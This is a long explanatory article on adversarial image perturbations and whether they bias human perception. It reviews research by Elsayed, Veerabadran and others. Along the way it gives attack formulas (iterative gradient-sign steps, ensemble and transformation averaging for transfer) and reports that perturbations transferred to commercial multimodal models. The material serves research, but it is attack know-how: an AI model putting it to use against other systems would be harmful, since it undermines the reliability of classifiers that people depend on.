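# How small adversarial image perturbations affect people, and whether people can override them

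## Adversarial perturbations and how their effect on people is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that pushes a neural network towards a wrong answer. In the usual demonstration, an image classifier, which is a network that sorts pictures into categories, labels a photograph of a bear as "bear". Small changes to the photograph's pixel values, calculated from the network's internal workings, then switch the label to "truck". A person who looks at the changed photograph still sees a bear, perhaps with some faint grain over it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described this behaviour in 2013, and for some years researchers generally assumed that people were immune to these perturbations.

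When a person still sees a bear in the perturbed image, the perturbation may have had no effect on their vision, or it may have shifted their judgement slightly towards "truck" without outweighing the much stronger evidence for "bear". Experiments since 2018 point to the second possibility, with small effects in the direction of the network's error. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) calls the evidence for the original class the predominant signal, and the weaker evidence added by the perturbation the subordinate signal. The network's answer follows the subordinate signal, while the person's follows the predominant one. To test whether the subordinate signal also influences people, experimenters need a perturbation with some chance of affecting them and a task sensitive enough to detect a weak effect.

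### Finding a perturbation

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers. Each pixel has three (for red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255, so an image of 256 by 256 pixels, the size used in most of Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments, has 196,608 numbers. A classifier multiplies these numbers by weights learned in training, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and repeats this through many layers. The last layer produces a score for each class, and a formula then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. ImageNet, a standard training collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, 120 of which are dog breeds. Few people know all the breeds, so the studies of human vision combine them into a single class, "dog".

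Applying calculus to this chain of arithmetic shows how much a small increase in each of the 196,608 numbers would change the probability of "truck". The list of these slopes is called the gradient. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights while the images stay fixed, whereas an attack adjusts the image and keeps the weights fixed. A targeted attack raises the probability of one particular wrong class, such as "truck". An untargeted attack lowers the probability of the correct class and succeeds if the model chooses any wrong class.

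Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, prepared images for human participants with a procedure known as the iterative fast gradient sign method, and Veerabadran and colleagues used it again. Each round consists of a step and a correction:

Zₙ = Xₙ₋₁ − α · sign(∇J(Xₙ₋₁))

Xₙ = clip(Zₙ, X − ε, X + ε)

X is the original image, and Xₙ is the image after n rounds, with X₀ equal to X. J is the loss, −log P(target | image), which is large when the network gives the target class a low probability and falls to zero as that probability approaches 1. ∇J is the gradient of the loss, with one slope per pixel value. The sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative, so every pixel value changes by the same amount, the step size α. The minus sign makes each change go in the direction that lowers the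 loss. Zₙ is the provisional result, and the clip function then limits each of its values to within ε of the original.

ε (epsilon) is therefore the most that any pixel value may change, and it is the usual measure of a perturbation's strength. Elsayed and colleagues set α to 2 and, for most of their images, ε to 32, so a value that moved the same way in every round reached its limit after sixteen. Veerabadran and colleagues later went down to ε = 2, less than 1% of the range from black to full brightness. For an untargeted attack the same two lines apply, with −log(1 − P(correct class | image)) as the cost.

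Changes this small can overturn a classification partly because there are so many of them. To a first approximation, the change in a network's score is the sum, over all pixel values, of slope times change. With random noise, some terms are positive and others negative, so they largely cancel. The sign step makes every term move the score in the intended direction, so they add up. If all the slopes had the same size, the sign step would change the score for an image with 196,608 values about 440 times as much as random noise typically would if it changed each value by the same amount. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this near-linear explanation in 2014. Other explanations compete with it, and why networks are so vulnerable is still an open question.

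Training is not the only cause of networks' vulnerability to small perturbations. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks with random weights. Such networks apply the same small filters across the whole image. They proved that for a broad family of these networks, with two classes and a fixed number of layers, a single gradient step on the image flips the output with probability of at least 95%. The output for the original image lies within a constant distance of the boundary between the classes, and the gradient there exceeds some constant and hardly changes nearby. A step of constant length therefore crosses the boundary, however many pixel values the image has. The image's length as a vector grows with the number of values, so the step is relatively tiny in a large image. The theorem does not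 cover trained networks.

In experiments, small perturbations often make standard image-classification networks fail. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, attacked a standard ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network trained only on ordinary images. They let no pixel value change by more than 4, and capped the sum of all changes at a level that would let only 1,275 values change by the full 4, under 1% of those in an image of the usual size. The attack still succeeded on 85% of the images that the network had classified correctly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that on the small CIFAR-10 images, a standard network's accuracy fell from 94.78% to zero under attack at ε = 8. Adversarial training, or training on perturbed images, reduces this loss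 of accuracy but does not eliminate it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examined four networks trained this way. Their accuracy was 42 to 62% at ε = 4, compared with 71 to 80% on unperturbed images.

### Transfer as the route to people

The attacks described so far are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute its gradient. In a black-box attack the attacker has neither. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists the two kinds separately in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025), along with a third category for transfer, the effect of a perturbation on a system other than the one it was computed on. Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed that a perturbation for one network often fools another with a different architecture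 or different training data. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found that perturbations computed on public models transferred reliably to current commercial systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose weights the researchers did not have.

The human brain is an extreme black box. Nobody has a list of its connection strengths or can calculate how a slightly higher red value in one pixel would alter the chance that a person answers "truck". Some black-box attacks use trial and error instead of gradients. The attacker submits many variants of an image and keeps those that move the output in the desired direction. Reznik and colleagues used this type of search on networks to generate new test images, and it went through 22 candidates a round for up to 500 rounds, or up to 11,000 candidates for one image. The method is poorly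 suited to people because they give one choice at a time, where the networks returned exact probabilities, and because they get tired and remember the picture. In practice, experimenters therefore rely on transfer, which means they compute the perturbation on networks and then test whether it affects people.

A perturbation may not affect people, because it may depend on a quirk of the one network used to create it. Researchers have two main ways to make that less likely.

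One is to attack an ensemble, several networks at once. Yanpei Liu and colleagues showed in 2016 that a perturbation which fools five networks is more likely to fool a sixth. Elsayed and colleagues used ten, and replaced the single network's probability in the cost J with a geometric mean across all of them:

P_ens(y | X) ∝ exp( average over k of log P_k(y | X) )

Here P_k is the probability that network k assigns to the target class y. A geometric mean is low if even one network's probability is near zero, so the attack does well only if it raises this probability in all ten networks. The researchers kept only images that fooled all ten, or at least seven in one especially hard condition. They then tested the images on two networks outside the ensemble, one of them adversarially trained, and the attack succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the classes and the condition.

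The other device is to average over transformations of the image. Veerabadran and colleagues recruited most of their participants online, where people sit at different distances from different screens, and wanted perturbations that would survive such differences. They looked for the perturbed image X′ that gives the largest value of

average over t of log P(target | t(X′)), with every value of X′ within ε of X

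where t is a random rotation of up to 30 degrees, a rescaling to between half and the full width, and a shift of up to a quarter of the width. A pattern that works only when every pixel lines up exactly scores badly on this average.

People who attack networks use the same technique for a similar reason. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), which tests whether perturbed images can protect exercises against AI cheating, combines an ensemble of six models with random cropping and resizing so that the perturbation does not depend too closely on how a particular model prepares its input. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) also combines transformations with an ensemble. On CIFAR-10 images, its best variant fooled four other networks an average of 91.2% of the time.

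Elsayed and colleagues put a layer in front of each network that blurs the image progressively away from the centre, as the human eye does, and suspected that it mattered. Veerabadran and colleagues kept the layer but could not detect that it reliably produced a strong increase in the effect on people, so ensembles and transformations seem more likely to matter.

### Measuring a weak influence

If a perturbation also affects people, but only weakly, asking them to name the animal would probably not reveal the effect, because they would say "bear" nearly every time, with or without the perturbation.

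A textbook model of perceptual decisions shows how a perturbation can affect perception without detectably changing people's answers. In the model, a person compares the evidence for "bear" with the evidence for "truck", random noise blurs the comparison, and the person answers "truck" whenever the noisy result favours it. If a perturbation shifts the evidence towards "truck" by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the effect on answers depends on how far "bear" leads. With a lead of four standard deviations, wrong answers rise from about 3 in 100,000 to about 5 in 100,000, which no realistic experiment would detect. With a lead of one, they rise from 15.9% to 18.4%. When neither class leads, "truck" answers rise from 50% to 54%. These numbers are only illustrative, but this pattern is why the human experiments all try in some way to shrink the original class's lead.

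One way to detect a small effect is to show images very briefly. In Elsayed and colleagues' experiment, participants looked at a cross in the middle of the screen for half a second to a second, then saw an image for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions). Ten high-contrast random patterns, called masks, followed immediately, each lasting 20 milliseconds. The visual system keeps processing an image after it leaves the screen, and the masks cut that processing short. Under these conditions people make mistakes even on unperturbed images, so a small additional influence can show up in their answers.

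Elsayed and colleagues had a second reason for showing the images briefly. In most image classifiers, information flows only from input to output, while the visual cortex also has many feedback connections, which need time to act. A short, masked display therefore probably makes human processing more like the network's. This helps produce an effect but makes it harder to interpret. If a bias appears at 63 milliseconds but not in normal viewing, the extra time may have removed the perturbation's influence, or it may only have restored the correct answer's lead, which hides that influence.

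The tasks also use forced choice, in which participants must pick one of the answers offered. With two answers and nothing to go on, people will pick each about half the time, so chance level is 0.5. Elsayed and colleagues included a condition where both answers were wrong. They might perturb a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog" and then ask whether it showed a cat or a dog. An aeroplane gives little support to either answer, and the researchers perturbed equal numbers of pictures in each direction, so participants would choose the targeted class half the time on average if the perturbations had no influence. Any reliable excess over half shows a bias towards the targeted class, though a participant who presses "dog" has not mistaken the aeroplane for a dog.

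Veerabadran and colleagues measured the effect without a time limit. They showed each participant two differently perturbed versions of the same photograph side by side, left them on the screen until the participant answered, and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. The main content of the photograph is the same in both versions, so it gives no reason to choose one over the other.

Establishing a weak bias takes many answers. Suppose the true rate is 52%, about what Veerabadran and colleagues found for the smallest perturbations in one experiment. In a batch of 100 answers, chance typically shifts the result by about five percentage points. It takes about 2,500 independent answers for a two-point difference from 50% to reach twice its standard error, the usual threshold for statistical significance. In that experiment, 389 people each judged 96 pairs, not counting attention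 checks, for a total of more than 37,000 answers across four values of ε.

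## Noticing a perturbation, being biased by it and being fooled by it

In the experiment with the 52% rate, one question might be which of two versions of an omelette photograph looks more like a cat. Someone who picks the version perturbed towards "cat" still sees an omelette, and may not have noticed that anyone altered the photograph. Reports of such experiments often run three outcomes together:

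- Noticing: the person can tell that someone has altered the image.
- Bias: the person's choices shift towards the class that the perturbation targets.
- Being fooled: the person gives the wrong class when asked what the image shows.

People often notice an alteration without being fooled by it. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), Zhou and Firestone used an attack that changes only 2% of the pixels, in a patch near the border, and leaves the main object in plain view. Of their participants, 87% picked the network's wrong label more often than chance. A person can do that while still seeing what the photograph shows, so the result is not evidence that they were fooled, and it is only weak evidence that they were biased. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers argue in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that this kind of agreement between people and networks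 is weak, varies a lot between people and images, and partly reflects educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When they controlled for such factors, agreement fell to near chance.

People can also be biased by a perturbation without noticing it or being fooled by it. The 52% rate comes from perturbations of ε = 2, which most people miss in a single image (see the detection data below). Veerabadran and colleagues found that even at ε = 16, people made relatively few errors when asked directly what a perturbed image showed.

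Finally, people can give the wrong class without being biased by a perturbation. They also misclassify unperturbed photographs when they see them only briefly, and a perturbation can cause errors by hiding the details that distinguish a cat from a dog. Veerabadran and colleagues ran a cat-or-dog task at ε = 32 with no time limit. Participants were wrong on 13.5% of the perturbed images, and on 8.9% when the same perturbations were turned upside down so that they no longer lined up with the picture. The researchers accept that hidden detail may explain some of the errors in their brief-display experiment. With only two possible answers, every error is also a choice of the targeted class, so we cannot tell from the error rate alone whether a perturbation biased people or hid detail they needed.

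### The dispute over the definition

An image altered to cause an error is usually called an adversarial example. Some definitions also require that people do not notice the change or that they still give the right answer. Elsayed and colleagues reject both requirements. They start from a 2017 definition by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, in which an adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to cause a model to make a mistake.

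Elsayed and colleagues say that a mistake is a departure from the correct answer, whoever gives it. For instance, whether a number is prime does not depend on what people think, and people in a hurry are probably not very good at telling. If an adversarial example instead had to produce an answer that differs from the human one, adversarial examples for humans would be impossible by definition.

They argue similarly that a person who changes their answer has perceived something different, so an imperceptible perturbation could, by definition, never change a person's answer. This is true if "imperceptible" means that the altered image looks the same as the original in every respect, but not if it means only that viewers don't suspect an alteration. Someone who sees only the perturbed version of a spider photograph, and takes it for a snake, may find nothing odd about the picture.

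Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, take the opposite view for what they call unrestricted adversarial examples, which attackers make by recolouring or regenerating an image with no limit on the change to its pixels. Their definition requires that the label most people choose stays the same, that the model's answer differs from that label, and that people rate the altered images as about as real as unaltered ones. This makes sense for testing attacks meant to get past both a model and a person looking at the same picture. The definition excludes any image that changes most people's answer, but it still allows for bias, since the most common label can stay the same while a few more people choose another.

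### How small is "small"?

Studies measure the size of a perturbation in two main ways, which makes them hard to compare. ε limits the change to each pixel value, while an L2 budget limits the total. If every value changes by the full ε, then

L2 = √N × ε / 255

where N is the number of values in the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. Changing every value by 2, 16 or 32 levels therefore gives an L2 size of about 3, 24 or 49. In the other direction, an L2 budget of 30 allows an average change of about 20 levels (30 × 255 / 388), where the average is the root mean square.

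The result depends on the size of the image:

| ε | L2 at 32 × 32 | L2 at 224 × 224 | L2 at 256 × 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 12.2 | 13.9 |
| 16 | 3.5 | 24.3 | 27.8 |
| 32 | 7.0 | 48.7 | 55.6 |

These are upper limits, because a perturbation that changes some values by less than ε has a smaller L2 size.

The two measures also allow different kinds of change. An attacker whose only limit is an L2 norm of 30 could reach it by turning 300 black pixels white, a patch of about 17 by 17. A limit of ε = 20 allows roughly the same total change, but only if the attacker spreads it over the whole image.

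Researchers have called perturbations of very different sizes "small". In the best-known demonstration, in which a network mistakes a panda for a gibbon, no value changes by even one level, and a standard image file could not store the difference. Elsayed and colleagues used changes of up to 32 levels (ε = 32) with people. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) convert this to an L2 size of 48.7 and object that it is far above the sizes usually studied in research on network robustness, which are below 10. Above about 20, they say, changing people's answers is trivial, because an attacker can paste in a picture of the target object. They cite *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), which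 demonstrated this. Arithmetic supports their claim, since an object that differs from its background by 50 levels on average can cover about 59 by 59 pixels at an L2 size of 20.

The objection is weaker against Elsayed and colleagues than one would expect from the number alone. They changed each value by at most 32 levels, which rules out most solid pasted objects but would allow a faint one. The objection does not apply to the smallest perturbations in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments, because ε = 2 on their 256-pixel images gives an L2 size of at most 3.5.

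### What people notice

Some of the perturbations in the human studies were large enough to notice. Elsayed and colleagues chose ε = 32 so that people could notice the perturbation on the screen, hoping that a larger change would transfer better. They also wanted it small enough that someone with unlimited time would still give the original class. Veerabadran and colleagues used values from 2 to 16, and only the lowest of these are near or below what people notice.

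*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) has the most direct data on how well people detect perturbations at low ε. Redgrave and Czajka recruited 330 people online and asked each to judge whether 50 bird images, 224 pixels square, were perturbed. The images were ten photographs, each shown unperturbed and at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8. Participants almost always missed the perturbations at ε = 1 and also did poorly at ε = 2. They detected them more than half the time at ε = 4 and more than 80% of the time at ε = 8. Participants had seen examples beforehand and saw each photograph several times, so someone who came across one such image unprepared would probably notice less.

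Two studies that measured perturbation size by L2 are consistent with this. Guo and colleagues showed 50 people two images in quick succession, each for a tenth of a second, and asked whether they were completely identical. At an L2 size of 1, an average change of about two-thirds of a level, people were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They scored 97.4% on check trials with two different photographs, so they were paying attention. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes...*, report from pilot data that an L2 size of 5 was still below the threshold for noticing noise. This is an average change of a little over 3 levels, just under the ε = 4 at which most of Redgrave and Czajka's perturbed images were noticeable.

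*On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019) includes a rating study that covers larger values of ε. In it, 36 people compared original and perturbed images side by side and rated the difference as 1 (not perceptible), 2 (perceptible) or 3 (perceptible and annoying). The mean rating was below 2 for every ε from 1 to 8. It was above 2.5 at 16 and 32, so more than half the ratings at those values must have been "annoying".

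None of this gives a single threshold for every picture. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested several measures of perturbation size, including the family that ε and L2 belong to, against people's judgements of when a difference becomes just noticeable. None matched well, so two perturbations of equal size can differ in visibility. For instance, Elsayed and colleagues remark that a small change can look larger in a dark part of an image.

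The purpose of an attack also affects how visible it is. According to *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019), visible artefacts appear when an attack has to work reliably against robust networks. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight people judged images from two pixel-based attacks to be unmodified only 11.5% and 19.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for unaltered images. Eight people are too few to give precise rates, but the gap is large.

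Across six unrestricted attacks, Fazlija and colleagues found a correlation close to zero between how real the altered images looked to people and how well they transferred, measured by how widely they fooled four other networks. Three of the attacks recolour images and three use image-generating models. In all, 346 people rated real and altered images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and they noticed all six attacks. Images altered by the least obvious attack averaged −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real images in the same test. For the most obvious attack, the averages were −1.69 and 1.03.

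That result concerns transfer between networks, and the attacks were unlike those in the experiments on human bias. Veerabadran and colleagues found that larger values of ε biased people more, but they found no credible evidence that conspicuous perturbations, such as a texture in an empty sky, had more influence than less conspicuous ones. They measured conspicuousness with an automatic index of image similarity, which may not capture everything people see. Still, their finding suggests that the bias is not simply a response to visible patterns.

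### Fooled, or looking at something else?

If a perturbation changes a person's answer, they may have been fooled, or the image may now really show something else. Deciding which requires a standard for the image's true class, and each of the obvious standards has problems.

Elsayed and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label that people gave the unperturbed image, because they assume that a small perturbation cannot change the true class. Tramèr and colleagues built cases where that assumption fails. Their small perturbations changed an image's class according to human labellers, while the network kept its original answer. Some of these networks came with a mathematical proof that no perturbation of that size could change their answers. Under Elsayed and colleagues' definition, the network is right and the labellers are fooled, but it seems more natural to say that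 the network failed to detect a real change.

Another standard is what people say when they can look for as long as they like. In the brief display, people often mistook one of Elsayed and colleagues' perturbed spiders for a snake. The researchers compared those answers with the answers of 13 participants who saw the image for longer in an email survey, and they are confident that their perturbations generally fooled hurried viewers without changing the true class. But they also show a photograph, left out of the experiment, of a cat that already looked rather like a dog. A perturbation of ε = 8 is enough to make it look more like a dog, even when people look for a long time. If unhurried viewers' answers define the true class, a perturbation that misled every one of them would count as having changed the class. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that research on fooling people without a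 time limit will need a better standard than human labels. This matters because perturbations made with adversarially trained networks can change what people see while staying within the usual limits.

The third option is to let the scene in front of the camera determine the correct answer. If the camera photographed a cat, the answer is "cat", even if everyone who sees the altered picture disagrees. This is the natural standard when a photograph serves as evidence of what was there. It gives odd results when someone pastes a dog over the cat, because a viewer who says "dog" is marked wrong for describing the picture correctly. Some images have no scene behind them, such as the screenshots and computer-rendered objects that Fazlija and colleagues had to remove from the ImageNet pictures they used.

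Whether people count as fooled therefore depends on the researcher's standard for a correct answer, and the choice of standard matters most when the perturbation is large or the original image is ambiguous. Researchers can test for bias without such a standard, because they can ask questions that have no correct answer, such as which omelette looks more like a cat.

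## The effect when an image is shown for a fraction of a second

Before Elsayed and colleagues ran their experiment, nobody had thoroughly tested whether perturbations affect people. Their participants saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second and then chose between two answers. One of the answers was right on most trials, which let the researchers count errors. They used the remaining trials, where neither answer was right, to look for bias in participants' choices.

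### How the experiment worked

The 38 participants came from the researchers' institute, though none worked on the team's projects. Each session used one pair of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. Many people did sessions with more than one pair, and each person completed between 140 and 950 trials. The researchers removed photographs that people could sort by overall colour or brightness. For instance, they left out pets on large green lawns, because almost all of those were dogs.

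They perturbed each photograph towards the other class in its pair, so cats towards "dog" and dogs towards "cat". The ensemble consisted of ten convolutional networks with six designs. The blurring layer in front of each network worked as a simple artificial retina. It blurred each point in the picture according to how far the point would be from the centre of gaze for someone sitting 61 cm from the screen, with the amount of blur based on measurements of macaque vision. The pictures were about 15 cm square, so the middle of each edge was 7 degrees from the centre of gaze, well outside the area of sharpest vision. Without the layer, an attack might depend on fine detail near the edges that participants could not see.

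In the main conditions ε was 32. The researchers first compressed each photograph's pixel values into the range from 40 to 215, so that the perturbation could not push any value below black or above full brightness. A change of 32 levels is therefore about 18% of the photograph's range and 12.5% of the full scale. The unperturbed pictures had the same reduced contrast.

The picture disappeared after 63 or 71 milliseconds, before participants could look at a second spot, and the ten masks that followed lasted 200 milliseconds in total. Participants could press a button from the moment the picture appeared until 2.2 seconds after the last mask (2.5 in some sessions), so they had more than two seconds to think about what they had briefly seen.

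Researchers commonly assume that a short display limits feedback in the brain, but there is weak evidence against this. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026) makes the assumption even for masked displays of 200 milliseconds, on the grounds that human processing is probably still mostly one-way at that point. If short displays left only a first pass of processing that everyone shares, different people might make mistakes on the same pictures more often. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (2026) found no such increase at shorter display times. This evidence is weak because the measure is noisy and only indirectly related to feedback.

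### What each condition was for

Each picture appeared in one of four conditions:

- Clean: the photograph without a perturbation.
- Perturbed: the photograph with a perturbation towards the other class in the pair.
- Flipped: the photograph, still upright, with its perturbation turned upside down.
- False: a photograph from an unrelated class, such as an aeroplane, perturbed towards one of the two answers. Here ε was 40.

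People could make more errors on perturbed pictures than on clean ones because any added noise makes a picture harder to recognise. The flipped condition tests this explanation by turning the perturbation upside down. This preserves the sizes of its changes, its colours and the coarseness of its pattern, but the changes no longer line up with the parts of the picture that the attack computed them for.

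On the two networks outside the ensemble, flipped perturbations produced the targeted class for at most 1.5% of pictures, compared with at least 57% for upright ones. Flipped perturbations still reduced the two networks' accuracy, from 96% to 100% on clean pictures to between 85% and 95%, according to slides in which Elsayed and colleagues presented the work. A flipped perturbation therefore affects a network much as ordinary noise would, lowering its accuracy somewhat without pushing it towards a particular class.

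The false condition tests whether perturbations push people in a particular direction. Call the share of "dog" answers d when the perturbation targets "dog", and c when it targets "cat". The researchers used equal numbers of each, so the share of answers that match the target is

(d + 1 − c) / 2

If perturbations only made pictures harder to recognise, d and c should be equal and this share would be one half, even if people strongly preferred one answer. Suppose unrecognisable things tend to look like dogs, so people press "dog" 70% of the time whatever the target. The share is still (0.7 + 1 − 0.7) / 2 = one half. It exceeds one half only if people answer "dog" more often when the target is "dog" than when it is not.

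### Results

Participants were less accurate on perturbed pictures than on clean or flipped ones. The comparison with flipped pictures is more informative. When Elsayed and colleagues averaged across all trials, that difference was highly significant for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

The preprint of the paper also contains a count of how many participants showed each difference:

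| Class pair | Participants | Less accurate on perturbed than on clean | Less accurate on perturbed than on flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The comparison with flipped pictures looks weaker here than the p-values suggest. If flipping made no difference, at least 22 of 35 people would still do worse on the upright perturbations about 9% of the time by chance. The equivalent figure is about 8% for spiders and snakes and 1% for broccoli and cabbage. These counts ignore the size of each person's difference, so they are a less sensitive test than one that uses every trial. Still, they show that the effect has many exceptions. In 30 of the table's 91 entries (35 + 24 + 32), the person did at least as well with the perturbation upright as with it flipped.

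In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues, including all seven researchers from the 2018 paper, reanalysed the comparison with flipped pictures. Across the three pairs, upright perturbations increased the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The team reports an effect size of d = 0.66, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. This value matches the formula for two separate groups of 91 people. But both error rates came from the same people, and if the reported test statistic comes from a paired test, the formula for paired measurements gives about 0.47.

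A more serious problem is that the 91 data points come from only 38 people. Someone misled by a perturbed image of a cat may also be easily misled by one of a cabbage, so the data points are not independent and the true uncertainty is probably larger than the interval suggests. In roughly the worst case, where a person's second and third data points added no information, the test statistic would fall from 4.46 to about 2.9 and the interval would widen to about 2 to 11 points. The effect would still be distinguishable from zero, so counting people more than once probably doesn't explain it.

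The perturbations affected people much less than they affected the networks. People made 4 to 9 more errors per hundred pictures, while the two networks outside the ensemble classified only 6% to 17% of the perturbed pictures correctly. In their slides, Elsayed and colleagues conclude that even people who see a picture this briefly are much more robust than the models.

The effect was much larger for some pictures. In one example from the slides, 2 of 7 people answered "cat" to a clean photograph of a dog. All 7 people who saw the perturbed version answered "cat", compared with 1 of the 6 who saw the flipped version. The researchers chose this example from more than a hundred dog photographs, each seen by only a few people, so it illustrates the effect but is weak evidence of its typical size.

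In the false condition, participants chose the targeted class more than half the time for all three pairs, a statistically significant excess in each case. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes, weaker for cats and dogs, and weakest for broccoli and cabbage. It was clearest in people's quicker answers. The false condition is better evidence of bias than the other conditions, but their 4 to 9 points are easier to cite, partly because the paper shows the false condition's rates only in a chart.

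### Did the perturbation add a dog or hide the cat?

The main weakness of the flipped control is that it matches the perturbation's statistics but not which parts of the object it covers. A perturbation computed for one photograph tends to follow what is in that photograph. Elsayed and colleagues noticed informally that theirs broke up some edges, strengthened others, altered textures and made use of dark areas. If a perturbation breaks up the outline of a cat's ears, the same marks might land on the carpet when flipped, where they wouldn't make the cat harder to recognize. People would then make more errors with the upright perturbation even if it contained nothing dog-like.

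A perturbation could produce the measured effect by hiding only a little detail. A person who cannot tell what a picture shows, and guesses between two answers, is wrong half the time, so making about 13 more pictures in every hundred unrecognisable would add 6.5 points to the error rate, the middle of the range. The 4.6-point gap that Veerabadran and colleagues found in their untimed cat-or-dog task is consistent with this explanation.

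A better control would damage the same details without favouring either answer. One approximation, which the experiment did not include, would be to perturb an image of a cat towards a third class, such as "truck", and still ask people whether it shows a cat or a dog. If they made as many errors as they did when the image was perturbed towards "dog", the likely cause would be that the perturbation hid details of the cat.

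Having only two answers causes a related problem, because someone who presses "snake" for a perturbed spider may have seen a snake, a lizard, a piece of rope or nothing recognisable. Veerabadran and colleagues raise this point and say the experiment had not established that the effect was specific to the targeted class. However, their description of the experiment in the main text covers only the clean, perturbed and flipped pictures and leaves out the false condition.

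The false condition answers the objection about hidden detail, at least as an explanation of the bias found there. Hiding parts of an aeroplane gives nobody a reason to prefer "dog" when the perturbation targets "dog" and "cat" when it targets "cat". Elsayed and colleagues wrote in the preprint that this result "partially" addressed the worry that perturbations simply degrade the picture, and changed this to "largely" in the published version. "Largely" seems fair as a claim that perturbations can push people towards a class at all, but too strong as a claim about how much of the increase in errors comes from that push.

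The class pairs also rank differently on the two measures. Broccoli and cabbage had the weakest bias in the false condition but the most lopsided count in the comparison with flipped pictures. Spiders and snakes had the strongest bias but only a borderline difference in accuracy. With 24 to 35 people per pair, this could easily be chance, and the smaller number of people may explain the borderline result for spiders and snakes. But the mismatch could also arise if hidden detail caused more of the errors for vegetables than for the other pairs.

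The false condition has its own limits. A participant who has to choose between "spider" and "snake" for a picture of neither must base the choice on something, and a faint curved line might be enough. The perturbations in this condition were also larger (ε = 40) than in the others. The false pictures had no flipped version, so we can't tell whether a perturbation has to fit the picture underneath it or would produce the same bias on any background.

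The way the researchers selected the false pictures may also be a problem, because they kept a picture only if it fooled at least seven of the ten networks. A photograph that already looks slightly like a dog is probably easier to push towards "dog" than towards "cat", so it is more likely to be kept as a dog-targeted picture. If many photographs passed for only one of the two classes, participants would favour the targeted class a little even without any perturbation. It's unclear how much this matters, but showing participants the same photographs unperturbed, with the same two answers, would have settled it.

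### Reviews and attempts to find the effect again

In the public NeurIPS reviews of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues, one reviewer supported publication but wondered whether people sometimes pressed the wrong button, since the researchers randomly assigned the classes to the buttons in each session. Such mistakes should be about equally common in every condition, so they would tend to hide a bias rather than create one. The published version also mentions labels next to the buttons and practice trials with feedback, neither of which appears in the preprint. The same reviewer suggested varying the time limit, which the experiment did not do systematically.

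A second reviewer was positive, but warned that experimental psychology was outside their field. The third was more sceptical and thought the time limit made the findings less useful, because people usually look at things for as long as they want. This reviewer also suspected that people chose the targeted class because cats and dogs look alike when seen briefly. That can't explain the results in the false condition, where the photograph showed neither animal and any general preference for one answer cancels out. But it is a fair point about the accuracy results. All three pairs consist of things people might confuse at a glance, so those results don't show whether a perturbation could make someone mistake a cat for a truck.

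No other group appears to have published a direct replication. The closest independent test is part of *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023). They perturbed photographs using a standard ResNet-50, showed each one to people online for 200 milliseconds, and asked which of nine kinds of animal it showed. The perturbations hardly changed people's answers and did not move them towards the targeted class.

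Gaziv and colleagues changed almost everything that Elsayed and colleagues had done to make a weak influence visible, so this result is not a straightforward failure to replicate. They attacked one network instead of ten, which made their perturbations less likely to transfer. Their L2 budget was at most 30, compared with up to about 49 in the earlier study. Participants saw each picture for about three times as long, with no mask to cut processing short, and the correct answer was among their nine options. Under those conditions, the original class probably had such a large lead that a small push towards another class would seldom change anyone's answer. The result suggests that the 2018 effect depends on how the researchers made the perturbations, on the short masked display, or on both, but it doesn't show which.

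## The effect when people can look as long as they like

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit in Experiments 2 to 4 of their 2023 paper (Experiment 1 is the brief-display study). Participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side, differing only in their perturbations, and chose between them. This comparison is sensitive enough for much smaller perturbations than the ε = 32 of the brief display, so the researchers used ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16.

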